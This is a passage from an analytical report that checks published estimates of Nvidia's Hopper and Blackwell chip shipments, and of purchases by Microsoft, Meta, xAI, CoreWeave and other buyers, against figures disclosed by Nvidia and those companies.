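- Huang may have rounded. On a slide that also showed $500 billion, $126 billion could have become $100 billion.
- Nvidia earns some money from servers and server parts, which raises revenue per chip. Epoch AI concedes that Huang's total should arguably include this money too.
- The model ignores the L40, a cheaper data-center GPU, and so credits its sales to Hopper. One analyst forecast $2 to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, and Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that the total approached $20 billion.
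- Software and other extras may bring in more than the model assumes. Doubling an allowance of 3% would remove less than $4 billion from Hopper.
- The A100 or Blackwell may deserve a larger share of revenue.

The last explanation can account for only part of the $26 billion, though it would also help explain the missing Blackwells. From February to October 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $111.0 billion, including $4.6 billion from the H20. Even if Nvidia sold no H100s or H200s after January 2025, Blackwell's total would be at most about $117 billion, including $11 billion from the previous quarter. The model already assigns about $100 billion to Blackwell, so at most $17 billion could move to Blackwell. The real amount must be much smaller, since Hopper sales were rising in the middle of the year.

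Rounding therefore probably explains a good part of the difference. The slide could also have left out some Asian countries besides China, since Huang first described the figure as sales in the West alone. Both the revenue and the number of chips would then be lower than Epoch AI's worldwide estimate. But Huang corrected himself at once, and Epoch AI does not list this among its explanations.

### What the agreement is worth

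Epoch AI released its database ten weeks after the keynote, so both comparisons reconcile its estimates with totals Nvidia had already announced. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) also records the price increase that kept the Hopper count near Nvidia's total.

Using published prices, an analyst working from the same $126 billion in revenue in September 2025 could reasonably have estimated well over 4.3 million Hoppers. SemiAnalysis gave $24,000 as the average price of both the H100 and the H200 in 2024, and the Financial Times quoted the firm that September for prices of $20,000 to $23,000. At $24,000 throughout, $126 billion would have bought 5.25 million Hoppers, 31% more than Nvidia announced. Prices were probably higher during the 2023 shortage, so that is an extreme case.

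Epoch AI has more confidence in its Nvidia estimates than in those for any other company, and describes Nvidia's disclosures as corroborating them. For Hopper, that overstates the support, because the disclosure helped to set the prices. The Blackwell result is somewhat stronger evidence, because Epoch AI built those prices from reports about racks, mentions no adjustment toward Huang's figure, and published the 15% shortfall without trying to remove it. A model fitted to his figure would have come closer. But Epoch AI already knew the figure when it chose its ranges, so it is unknown how far off a blind estimate would have been.

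### Estimates made before the keynote

In February 2025, eight months before Huang spoke, Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips. It put Hopper's part at 3.0 × 10²¹ operations per second in the last quarter of 2024, or 77% of the total. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so this equals 3.0 million H100s. The figure must be for 16-bit operations, because the chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and the same figure would then mean 1.5 million H100s, which Hopper's revenue up to then would price at around $70,000 each.

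Comparing this with Huang's 4 million requires estimating how many Hoppers Nvidia sold in 2025. If Hoppers brought in 10% to 20% of compute revenue between February and October, at about $25,600 each, Nvidia sold 430,000 to 870,000. Subtracting those sales from his total leaves 3.1 to 3.6 million at the start of the year, and the February estimate is 4% to 16% below that. The actual shortfall may be larger, because the estimate's table has a single row for Hopper, which may include the versions sold in China. It may also be zero, because Huang's rounding could shift the total by half a million in either direction.

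This comparison comes closest to testing a worldwide Nvidia estimate made before the disclosure. It supports the February figure only weakly, because adjusting for the difference in dates relies on Epoch AI's later model. The February series also appears to subtract retired chips, since its total for the A100's generation falls during 2024. That matters little for Hoppers, which were all under three years old.

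Omdia's figures from 2023 are even harder to test. It estimated that Nvidia shipped over 300,000 H100s in the second quarter of that year. Tom's Hardware reported this as "900 tons" of chips, but Omdia calculated that weight from the unit count, at 3 kilograms each, so it isn't an independent check. The estimate probably includes the H800, the version for China. Huang's total of 4 million excludes China and covers roughly three years, so it wouldn't conflict with Omdia's estimate for one quarter even if that estimate were off by half.

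Nvidia's revenue is a better check here, although Omdia may well have known it when making its estimate. The company's data-center revenue was $10.3 billion in the quarter from May to July 2023, and compute typically makes up 80% to 85% of that, or $8.2 to $8.8 billion. At the middle of Epoch AI's price range for that year, Omdia's 300,000 H100s would have cost $9.2 billion, which is more than all of Nvidia's compute revenue, and Nvidia was still selling many A100s. Omdia's estimate fits the revenue only if the average price was much lower, perhaps the $24,000 that SemiAnalysis reported for GPUs in a server. Omdia's quarter also began a month earlier than Nvidia's, when sales were smaller. Epoch AI's February 2025 series shows Hopper growing by the equivalent of only 70,000 to 100,000 H100s around that time. The two estimates differ by a factor of three or more, and Nvidia's revenue suggests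 that Omdia's was too high.

The title of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* is misleading, because Omdia's estimate for that quarter was nearly half a million A100s and H100s combined. Half a million H100s would have cost about $15.4 billion, more than the $14.5 billion in revenue from Nvidia's whole data-center business that quarter. Dividing the compute revenue by the combined estimate gives $23,000 to $25,000 per chip. That is between the price of an A100, $10,000 to $15,000, and the price of an H100, so the estimate is plausible. Huang's Hopper total can't be used to check the estimate because it excludes A100s.

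TechInsights used a broader count still, estimating that Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, close to Hopper's lifetime total. Dividing the $38.9 billion of compute revenue from roughly that year by 3.76 million gives about $10,300 per chip, which is about the lowest price for an A100. The count must therefore include many inexpensive cards, which Epoch AI's model leaves out. Only a disclosure of all Nvidia's data-center GPU shipments for 2023 could test the estimate, and comparing it with the Hopper total would wrongly make it look far too high.

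### Nvidia's figures since October 2025

Nvidia appears not to have updated its worldwide unit totals since the keynote. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of projects amounting to five million GPUs, but customers had only announced those projects, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. A quarter later, Nvidia listed among its highlights a deal with Meta covering "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs that Meta plans to deploy. At the company's next big conference, in March 2026, Huang raised his demand forecast, which is in dollars, to at least $1 trillion through 2027, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026).

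The closest thing to a newer total is Nvidia's report that customers had deployed nearly 9 gigawatts of Blackwell equipment, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (2026) cited in April 2026. Blackwell chips are rated at 1,000 to 1,400 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which implies 3.2 to 4.5 million chips. Huang's rule of thumb from October, 8,000 to 9,000 racks per gigawatt, implies 5.2 to 5.8 million, although he was describing Rubin racks. These chip counts vary too widely to separate good shipment estimates from poor ones.

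Huang's forecast of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, or 10 million packages, by the end of 2026 may eventually be more useful. Nvidia may say in 2027 how many it shipped. If estimators publish their own totals before then, give intervals, and state clearly whether they count dies or packages, that disclosure could be used to test estimates made in advance, which was not possible with the 2025 slide.

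## Purchases by cloud companies and xAI

Nvidia's worldwide totals can't show whether an estimator divided the chips correctly among buyers. Part of that division can be tested fairly for 2024, because Omdia's figures for the largest buyers appeared in December 2024, three months before Nvidia gave a combined count for four of them.

### Omdia's estimates for 2024

Most of the figures below come from *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024). The figure for xAI and Tesla comes from the trade publication DCD, and the one for Oracle comes from Epoch AI.

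| Buyer | Hoppers bought in 2024, according to Omdia |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 |
| Tencent | about 230,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 |

These add up to 1.86 million chips, about 69% of the 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold that year. Nvidia declined to comment on Omdia's report. The press accounts give no ranges for Omdia's estimates, so only the size of its errors can be tested.

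### Nvidia's count for four cloud providers

At Nvidia's conference in San Jose on March 18, 2025, Jensen Huang showed a chart of Hopper shipments to "the top four CSPs" (cloud service providers). In the transcript, he names them as Amazon, Azure, GCP and OCI, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle (*NVIDIA at GTC 2025*, 2025). The next day, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked Huang about the chart and gave its Hopper figure as 1.3 million for calendar 2024 (*NVIDIA at GTC Financial Analyst Q&A*, 2025).

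This comparison tests an estimate that was public three months before the disclosure. Both Omdia's estimate and the disclosure refer to Hoppers in 2024, and a Hopper contains one die, so counting dies or packages gives the same number.

| Fourth company | Omdia's sum | Difference from 1.3 million | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 975,000 | −25% | −0.29 |
| Meta | 1,074,000 | −17% | −0.19 |

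The comparison should include Oracle rather than Meta, because Huang named Oracle's cloud and Meta doesn't run a comparable public cloud. Treating the "top four" as the four biggest spenders would include Meta and make Omdia's error look about a third smaller. If 1.3 million is a rounded figure for anything from 1.25 to 1.35 million, Omdia's sum was still 22% to 28% too low.

Huang had little reason to exaggerate the Hopper figure. He was using it as a baseline to show how much faster Blackwell was growing, and a higher baseline would have made the difference look smaller.

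Nvidia gave only a combined count, so the individual estimates remain untested. If all four of Omdia's estimates were too low by the same proportion, Microsoft bought about 647,000 Hoppers. If Omdia was right about the other three companies, Microsoft bought 810,000. The Information reported that Microsoft was Nvidia's biggest customer in 2024, which supports Omdia's ranking but not its estimate of how many Hoppers Microsoft bought.

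### Why Omdia's sum was low

Omdia published its figures before the year was over, and Epoch AI suggests they may cover only part of it. If the companies bought at a steady rate, a count that stopped at the end of September would miss a quarter of the year's purchases, equal to the gap. If the count instead ran through November, it would miss only a twelfth, and scaling it up to a full year would give 1.06 million, still 18% below Nvidia's figure. Neither Confino nor DCD gives a cutoff date, and both present the numbers as purchases for the year.

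A difference between orders and deliveries is less likely to explain the gap. In a growing market, a count of orders should have been higher than Nvidia's count of shipments, but Omdia's count was lower. It's unclear whether Omdia counted orders or deliveries, because DCD uses "bought", "ordering" and "purchasing" for different companies in the same short passage.

A lag in the other direction could explain more. Omdia relies partly on server shipments, so it may have counted the same chips later than Nvidia did. Nvidia's compute revenue grew about 2.6-fold between its 2024 and 2025 financial years. At that rate, counting every chip half a quarter later would lower the annual total by about 11%, and a full quarter later by about 21%.

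Huang's chart may also have covered only the companies' cloud businesses and left out chips that Microsoft or Google bought for other purposes. Omdia estimated purchases by whole companies, so in that case its shortfall was larger than 25%.

Nvidia's revenue suggests that the 1.3 million figure is about right. Cloud providers accounted for roughly 45% of the company's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2024 and about half two quarters later. The 1.3 million is 48% of Epoch AI's total of 2.7 million Hoppers, while Omdia's 975,000 is 36%. For 975,000 to be 45% of the total, Epoch AI's total would have to be about 25% too high.

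An early cutoff and a lag in server deliveries could together explain the whole shortfall, though there is no direct evidence for either. Anyone who took the published numbers as full-year totals would have underestimated these four companies' purchases by about a quarter.

### The 3.6 million Blackwells

Huang's chart also showed 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs for the same four companies. Manufacturing Dive reported that Nvidia had already sold them that year, and that they were nearly triple the number of Hoppers sold in 2024. But Huang told financial analysts the next day that the cloud companies had ordered them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025). He said the figure understated demand because it left out Meta, smaller cloud companies and startups.

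The 3.6 million are dies, so the orders were for 1.8 million chips. Rasgon estimated their value at $50 to $70 billion and told Huang that this seemed like a lot. Nvidia had earned $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter that ended in January, enough for about 330,000 chips at $33,000 each. Huang said in his keynote that Blackwell had "just started shipping". Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by late October. If the four companies received half of them, in line with their share of revenue, they still had only 1.5 million.

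Orders also aren't always filled as planned. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s by August 2024, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell racks by January 2025. Customers canceled or delayed at least some of those orders when the racks overheated.

Huang told the analysts that investors worried efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1 would reduce the need for chips, and that there were rumors of cancellations. He had shown the chart to answer these concerns without giving a forecast. The chart suited that purpose, but it compared a full year of Hopper shipments with less than three months of Blackwell orders, and it counted Blackwell dies rather than chips. Counted in chips, the ratio of Blackwells to Hoppers falls from 2.8 to 1.4.

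### From chip counts to ownership shares

Epoch AI uses Omdia's estimates to work out what share of Nvidia's chips each company owns. It adds up Omdia's figures for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which come to 1,199,000 chips. It assumes that the five companies provided 45% of Nvidia's revenue, and divides that 45% among them in proportion to their chips. Microsoft's share, for example, is 485,000 ÷ 1,199,000 × 45%, or about 18%.

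Epoch AI combines the results with Bloomberg analysts' estimates, rounds them, and divides by 0.88, because data center sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

| Company | Omdia, rescaled (share of total revenue) | Bloomberg, January 2025 (share of total revenue) | Epoch AI (share of data-center revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% |
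| Amazon | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Google | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Oracle | 4.7% | no estimate | about 5% |

The two sets of analysts agree closely on how the purchases were divided. Their agreement on the total does not corroborate either estimate, because Epoch AI chose the 45% to match Bloomberg's figures plus an amount for Oracle.

Finally, Epoch AI applies each share to its own estimate of Nvidia's sales, leaving out chips made for China. It adds 3% to 6% more chips because big buyers get a discount. If they make up half the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other customers, each of their dollars buys (1 − 0.5*d*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. This is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. The model repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to produce a range.

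Omdia's low totals hardly matter with this method. If Omdia missed a quarter of every company's purchases, each company's share of the five-company total would stay the same, and the number of chips comes from Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales instead. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have a combined share of about 42%, and 42% of 2.7 million Hoppers, with the discount included, is 1.17 to 1.20 million. That is 8% to 10% below Nvidia's March 2025 count of 1.3 million, whereas Omdia's raw sum is 25% below it. Epoch AI wrote up the method a year after Huang showed his chart, so this is a reconciliation, although the researchers don't appear to have used the chart.

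Rescaling doesn't correct errors that differ between companies. Suppose Omdia was right about Meta and all the missing chips belonged to the four cloud providers. Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue would then be 224,000 ÷ 1,524,000 × 45%, or 6.6% instead of 8.4%. If Meta instead bought 340,000 Hoppers, as it had planned, its share would be 9.3%. The combined count for the four cloud providers isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to Meta's actual share.

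Oracle's share has the least support. The 2024 figure depends on Omdia alone. For 2025, Epoch AI raised it to 7% or 8%, mainly because Oracle's capital spending had grown to about half of Meta's. That share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI checked this against Oracle's largest project, the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which had about 250,000 by September. This is only a rough check, because Oracle's largest site could plausibly hold anywhere from a third to two-thirds of its purchases.

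In March 2026, Huang said that the top five hyperscalers provide 60% of Nvidia's business, according to Semafor's *Nvidia expects $1 trillion in chip orders through 2027* (2026). Epoch AI's shares for most of 2025 add up to 59% or 60%. This match provides only limited support for the estimates, because Epoch AI had fitted the shares to Nvidia's earlier statements about large cloud providers. Huang's figure is also higher than the share of slightly over 50% that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in January 2026, though he may have meant a longer period.

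### xAI and Tesla in 2024

Omdia's figure of about 200,000 Hoppers covers both Tesla and xAI, which are run by Elon Musk. Most of xAI's chips are in two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The first 100,000 Hoppers at Colossus 1 were running by September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that another 100,000 were running by February 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 95% of the second batch was running at the end of 2024, which would mean xAI was operating about 140,000 to 195,000 Hoppers at Colossus 1 then. xAI also trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s, but it rented those from Oracle, so they belong in Oracle's count.

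Chips that began running in January or February had probably arrived weeks earlier, so xAI may have received nearly 200,000 Hoppers in 2024. That would leave almost none of Omdia's total for Tesla.

Tesla told investors that its AI training capacity was equal to 120,000 H100s at the end of September 2025. It didn't explain how it converted other chips, and the figure includes everything it had installed by then, so it could have bought between very few and about 120,000 Hoppers in 2024. Adding xAI's chips gives a range of 140,000 to 320,000 for the two companies. Omdia's estimate could therefore be 43% too high or 38% too low. It is more likely too low, because it would be too high only if Tesla bought few Hoppers and many of xAI's second batch arrived after New Year.

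### xAI at the end of 2025

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and described xAI's data centers in its filings for a stock market listing that spring. Epoch AI dates its methodology for chip ownership to April, before those filings. It put xAI's computing capacity at about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or around 3% of Nvidia AI chips sold since 2022. Because the methodology came first, the filings can be used to test the estimate. The test is limited, however, because the researchers had taken the mix of chips at each site from the company's earlier statements.

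SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, gives the capacity in watts. The company multiplies the number of installed GPUs by their "all-in power draw", leaving out cooling and other building overhead. By this measure, it had 1.0 gigawatts on March 31, 2026. SpaceX also reports that the second cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB300s, a type of Blackwell, and 220 megawatts of computing power.

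To compare the two, the table converts the estimated chip counts to power using Epoch AI's figures of 1,453 watts per Hopper and 2,090 watts per Blackwell, which include each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. For the second cluster, it uses SpaceX's own figure of 220 megawatts.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1: 200,000 Hoppers | 200,000 | 291 MW |
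| Colossus 1: 30,000 Blackwells | 76,000 | 63 MW |
| Colossus 2, first cluster: 110,000 Blackwells | 278,000 | 230 MW |
| **Estimate for the end of 2025** | **554,000** | **about 580 MW** |
| Colossus 2, second cluster: 110,000 Blackwells | 278,000 | 220 MW |
| **All four groups** | **832,000** | **about 800 MW** |

Even with the second cluster, these chips account for only about 800 of the 1,000 megawatts, leaving a gap of about 200. Rounding in SpaceX's figure could shrink the gap to 150 megawatts or widen it to 250. The Hoppers are unlikely to use enough extra power to explain it, because each would have to draw about 2,450 watts. Another 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 more Blackwells, or 250,000 H100-equivalents.

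SpaceX was planning a further phase of at least 220,000 GB300s at Colossus 2. SpaceX's measure counts installed GPUs, so it may include part of that phase before the chips were in use. If SpaceX installed those chips between January and March 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is unaffected. If they were already installed in December, the true total was about 800,000 H100-equivalents and the estimate was about 31% too low.

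SpaceX's spending somewhat supports the later date. Its AI business had capital expenditures of $12.7 billion in 2025. At SemiAnalysis's rack prices of $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, the 140,000 Blackwells in the estimate would have cost $6.2 to $6.9 billion. Another 100,000 would have left only $1 to $2 billion for buildings, power equipment and everything else. The business spent another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. However, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, so SpaceX's accounts may not include the cost of every chip.

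Epoch AI points out that SpaceX did not report a capacity for the end of 2025. Using a satellite-based model, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 still had only the first 110,000 chips in January 2026, which also favors the lower total. But that is another Epoch AI estimate, and SpaceX's filing alone can't rule out an error of almost a third.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate of 635,000 H100-equivalents for xAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 587,000 to 787,000. Most of the increase comes from counting the computing power xAI used, including rented chips and smaller sites, instead of what it owned. The researchers also assumed a one-in-three chance that part of the second cluster was running by December 31. They used SpaceX's filing to set the model's minimum of 554,000, so the filing can't serve as an independent check on this version.

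### CoreWeave's chip count as an input

The cloud company CoreWeave gave unusually clear figures when it filed to sell shares in March 2025. It reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, up from 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 249,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, a difference of 0.4%. The close match is not evidence of the model's quality, because Epoch AI built the estimate from CoreWeave's figures.

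Epoch AI also uses the disclosure to estimate CoreWeave's fleet in 2025, when the company reported its power capacity each quarter but not its number of GPUs. CoreWeave's figures for 2024 imply that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI uses this as the power per Hopper GPU and calculates the power per Blackwell GPU from server specifications. It then divides the capacity added in 2025 among chip types according to Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation. It estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, equivalent to 781,000 H100s.

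CoreWeave's count can still be used to check one part of the method, the conversion of power to chip counts. Another way to calculate a Hopper's power, from Epoch AI's work on data centers, is to take the server's rated power per GPU and add 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 1,454 watts. Dividing 290 megawatts by that number gives about 199,000 GPUs, 1% more than CoreWeave added. This suggests that power figures can be converted to chip counts quite accurately when the type of chip is known, as it was in 2024. In 2025 CoreWeave was installing a mixture of Hoppers and two kinds of Blackwell, so the conversion depends on a guess at the mixture.

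Epoch AI's 90% interval for the GPUs CoreWeave added in 2025 is only 237,000 to 258,000. It assumes that CoreWeave's purchases followed Nvidia's overall sales mix, apart from the timing, so the true number could fall outside the interval if CoreWeave favored one generation. Epoch AI also checked its estimate against CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, which was $5.1 billion. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion if customers used 80% of it and about $5.5 billion if they used 90%, so the check is too imprecise to confirm such a narrow interval.

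Neither Confino nor DCD mentions CoreWeave when reporting Omdia's estimates of purchases by Nvidia's customers. Based on its filing, however, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs in 2024, nearly all of them Hoppers. That is more than Omdia's figure for Google and roughly equal to its figure for Amazon.

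## Meta's stated H100 totals

Nvidia's count of Hoppers for four cloud providers left out Meta, so we can't use it to check Omdia's estimate that Meta bought 224,000 of them in 2024. Meta's own statements come closer to providing a check. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Some readers took this number as the size of Meta's fleet, which makes Omdia's estimate look slightly high. Others took it as one year's purchases, in which case the estimate looks far too low.

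### What Meta announced

Zuckerberg posted the target on Instagram on January 18, 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* quotes him describing infrastructure "including 350,000 H100s by the end of this year", or almost 600,000 H100-equivalents counting other GPUs. In an interview published around the same time, he said Meta would own more than 340,000 H100s by year-end.

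He repeated the target on an earnings call on February 1, saying "we'll have about 350k H100s" and putting the total at around 600,000 H100-equivalents (Meta, 2024). In an engineering post on March 12, Meta (2024) was more cautious, saying it was "aiming" to expand its infrastructure to include 350,000 H100s, as part of a portfolio with the computing power of nearly 600,000 H100s.

All four statements describe a goal for the end of 2024. In the March post, Meta also said it had already built two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each and was using this cluster design to train Llama 3.

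### A fleet or a year's purchases

Zuckerberg spoke of what Meta would "have" and own at the end of the year, so his totals cover every H100 Meta had bought by then, including those from 2023. The February wording is clearest because "build-out" in the March post could mean only new equipment.

The total of 600,000 H100-equivalents also suggests that the 350,000 H100s included those Meta already had. That reading leaves 250,000 H100-equivalents for other GPUs. If Meta had instead planned to buy 350,000 H100s on top of the roughly 150,000 that Omdia thought it already had, it would have had 500,000 H100s, leaving only 100,000 H100-equivalents for older Nvidia chips and AMD's MI300s. Omdia later estimated that Meta bought 173,000 MI300s in 2024 alone, according to heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*.

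Several outlets still reported the 350,000 figure as a purchase, as in SiliconANGLE's headline *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024). TechPowerUp's *Meta Will Acquire 350,000 H100 GPUs* (2024) quoted Zuckerberg's post correctly, but then added the 350,000 to Meta's existing GPUs, as if none of those were H100s. After the March post, ITPro's *Meta unveils two new GPU clusters used to train its Llama 3* said that Meta would acquire 350,000 H100s to expand its portfolio. PC Gamer's *Meta's insatiable appetite for Nvidia AI chips* correctly described growth from 150,000 to 350,000.

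Epoch AI also treats the target as a purchase plan. Its chip ownership methodology states that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, or about 12.5% of the 2.7 million it estimates Nvidia sold. The 340,000 probably comes from the January interview, in which Zuckerberg was describing what Meta would own. If the target was for Meta's total fleet, Meta needed only about 200,000 more H100s, or 7.4% of Nvidia's estimated Hopper sales. Using 200,000 instead of 340,000 lowers Meta's calculated share of Nvidia's revenue from 9.3% to 6.0%.

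### Omdia's 150,000 for 2023

The fleet reading needs a starting point, usually Omdia's estimate that Meta bought 150,000 H100s in 2023. Reports differ on the period this number covers. Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs*, which cites Omdia's market update as its source, reported that Microsoft and Meta were each on track to receive 150,000 by the end of the year. TechSpot's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* gave the same period.

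The Tom's Hardware article that reported a combined count of A100s and H100s as half a million H100s also put Meta's 150,000 under its headline about third-quarter sales. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* and APH Networks' *Nvidia Reportedly Sold 500,000 H100 AI GPUs in Q3 Alone* then presented Omdia's figures for individual buyers as purchases in the latest quarter. The APH Networks article also said that the buyers' figures seemed to add up. Meta and Microsoft had 150,000 each, and Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent had 50,000 each, for a total of 500,000.

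The six buyers' figures add up to the half million only by coincidence. *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027* (Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis), Omdia's own account of the quarter, includes A100s in that total. If the buyers' figures covered the same quarter, those six companies would have taken Nvidia's entire output, and all of it would have been H100s.

Nvidia's revenue also rules out the quarterly reading. Meta's 150,000 H100s would have cost $4.6 billion at about $30,700 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for 2023. That is 32% of the $14.5 billion that Nvidia's data-center business earned in the quarter, and Microsoft would have accounted for another 32%. Spread over the financial year that ended in January 2024, the same chips come to about 10% of data-center revenue, close to the 11% share that Epoch AI gives Meta based on analysts' estimates.

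The 150,000 is therefore an estimate for the year, and partly a forecast, since SiliconANGLE (2023) reported it on November 27, before the year ended. In *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs*, Stephanie Palazzolo showed an Omdia chart of H100 and H800 shipments by customer to industry experts and AI practitioners, who thought it looked "directionally accurate". They may have been judging little more than how the buyers ranked.

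### Omdia's 2024 estimate against the target

If Meta had 150,000 H100s at the start of 2024, it needed 200,000 more to reach 350,000. Omdia's estimate of 224,000 is 12% above that. If Meta instead planned to buy 340,000 during the year, the same estimate is 34% too low.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Meta accounted for 9.3% of Nvidia's total revenue, or 10.6% of its data-center revenue. Applying the 10.6% share to Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 million Hoppers, and adding 3% to 6% for the discount that large buyers get, gives 294,000 to 302,000 Hoppers for Meta in 2024. The same calculation with Epoch AI's own share of 11%, which combines Omdia's and Bloomberg's figures, gives 306,000 to 315,000.

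| Estimate of Meta's purchases in 2024 | Compared with 200,000 (350,000 is a fleet) | Compared with 340,000 (a year's purchases) |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia: 224,000 | +12% (log error +0.11) | −34% (log error −0.42) |
| Bloomberg's share: 294,000 to 302,000 | +47% to +51% (+0.38 to +0.41) | −14% to −11% (−0.15 to −0.12) |
| Epoch AI's share: 306,000 to 315,000 | +53% to +57% (+0.42 to +0.45) | −10% to −7% (−0.11 to −0.08) |

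Reading 350,000 as a fleet rather than a year's purchases changes the sign of every error and reverses the ranking. Omdia's estimate is the closest if the figure is a fleet and the furthest off if it is a year's purchases. Zuckerberg described a fleet, so the middle column is the right one to use.

The table's baseline of 200,000 is uncertain, however, because it is Meta's target minus Omdia's 2023 estimate, and it is then used to check another Omdia estimate. If the 2023 estimate was off by 25% in either direction, Meta needed between 162,500 and 237,500 more H100s. Omdia's 224,000 would then be anywhere from 38% too high to 6% too low.

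Meta may also have received some H100s before 2023. When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Zuckerberg in April 2024, he assumed that Meta had started acquiring them in 2022. Zuckerberg said Meta made the early purchases because it needed capacity for Reels, its short-video product. Nvidia was selling mostly A100s until late 2022, so the number was probably small. If it was 20,000, Meta needed 180,000 more in 2024, and Omdia's estimate was 24% above that.

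Comparing fleet totals avoids the subtraction. Omdia's estimates for the two years add up to 374,000 Hoppers, 7% more than the 350,000 Meta was aiming for. Omdia's 2024 count includes H200s, while Zuckerberg mentioned only H100s, which could explain some or all of the difference.

### Did Meta reach the target?

As of April 2026, Epoch AI still knew of no confirmation from Meta that it had.

Meta's goal of 350,000 H100s was realistic. In late 2023, Galabov and colleagues reported that customers were waiting 36 to 52 weeks for H100 servers, so Meta had probably ordered many of its chips for 2024 before Zuckerberg announced the total. Zuckerberg later said that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, according to TweakTown's *Meta using over 100,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs for Llama 4*. That figure is only a minimum for the fleet, and it is far below 350,000.

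At the SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference in July 2024, Jensen Huang told Zuckerberg that Meta's H100s were "coming up on 600,000", according to the transcript in Coconote's *Mark Zuckerberg Discusses AI Innovations*. Zuckerberg replied only that Meta was a good customer. Huang was in a position to know Nvidia's shipments, but 600,000 H100s in July would have been 1.7 times Meta's target for December. The number matches Meta's planned total in H100-equivalents, which included older GPUs, so he was probably repeating that total.

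Journalists made the same substitution. Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg Tout Their Vision for AI* described the 600,000 as Nvidia GPUs that Meta was installing. Fortune (2024) also included "a reported 600,000 Nvidia GPUs", at roughly $30,000 each, in Meta's spending for the year. Those GPUs would have cost $18 billion, almost half of the $37 to $40 billion in capital expenditures that Meta expected. The 200,000 H100s that Meta needed would have cost about $6 billion at that price.

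By November 2024, some accounts were reporting Meta's target as if Meta had met it. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, listed Meta as having 350,000 H100s and described this as Meta's own disclosure. Someone who found only that page could easily mistake it for the missing confirmation that Meta had reached its target.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a much higher number. According to TweakTown's *Meta AI boss confirms the company has purchased around $30 billion worth*, he said in 2024 that Meta had bought another 500,000 GPUs, for a total of 1 million. Meta's plan for 2025 makes that total hard to believe. In January 2025 Zuckerberg expected to bring about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity online and end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs. If Meta had started the year with 1 million, the roughly 300,000 new GPUs would have used about 3,300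 watts each, well above Epoch AI's estimates of 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300.

Meta may well have passed 350,000 Hoppers. Omdia's 2024 estimates for the four cloud providers were 25% below Nvidia's count, and if its estimate for Meta was low by the same proportion, Meta bought about 299,000. That figure is within the range implied by Bloomberg's share and would have brought Meta's fleet to roughly 450,000. Epoch AI suggests that Meta may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells in 2024 than it had expected to, which could explain the higher total. If Meta did buy about 299,000, Omdia's estimate was 25% too low, even though it looks 12% too high when compared with the target.

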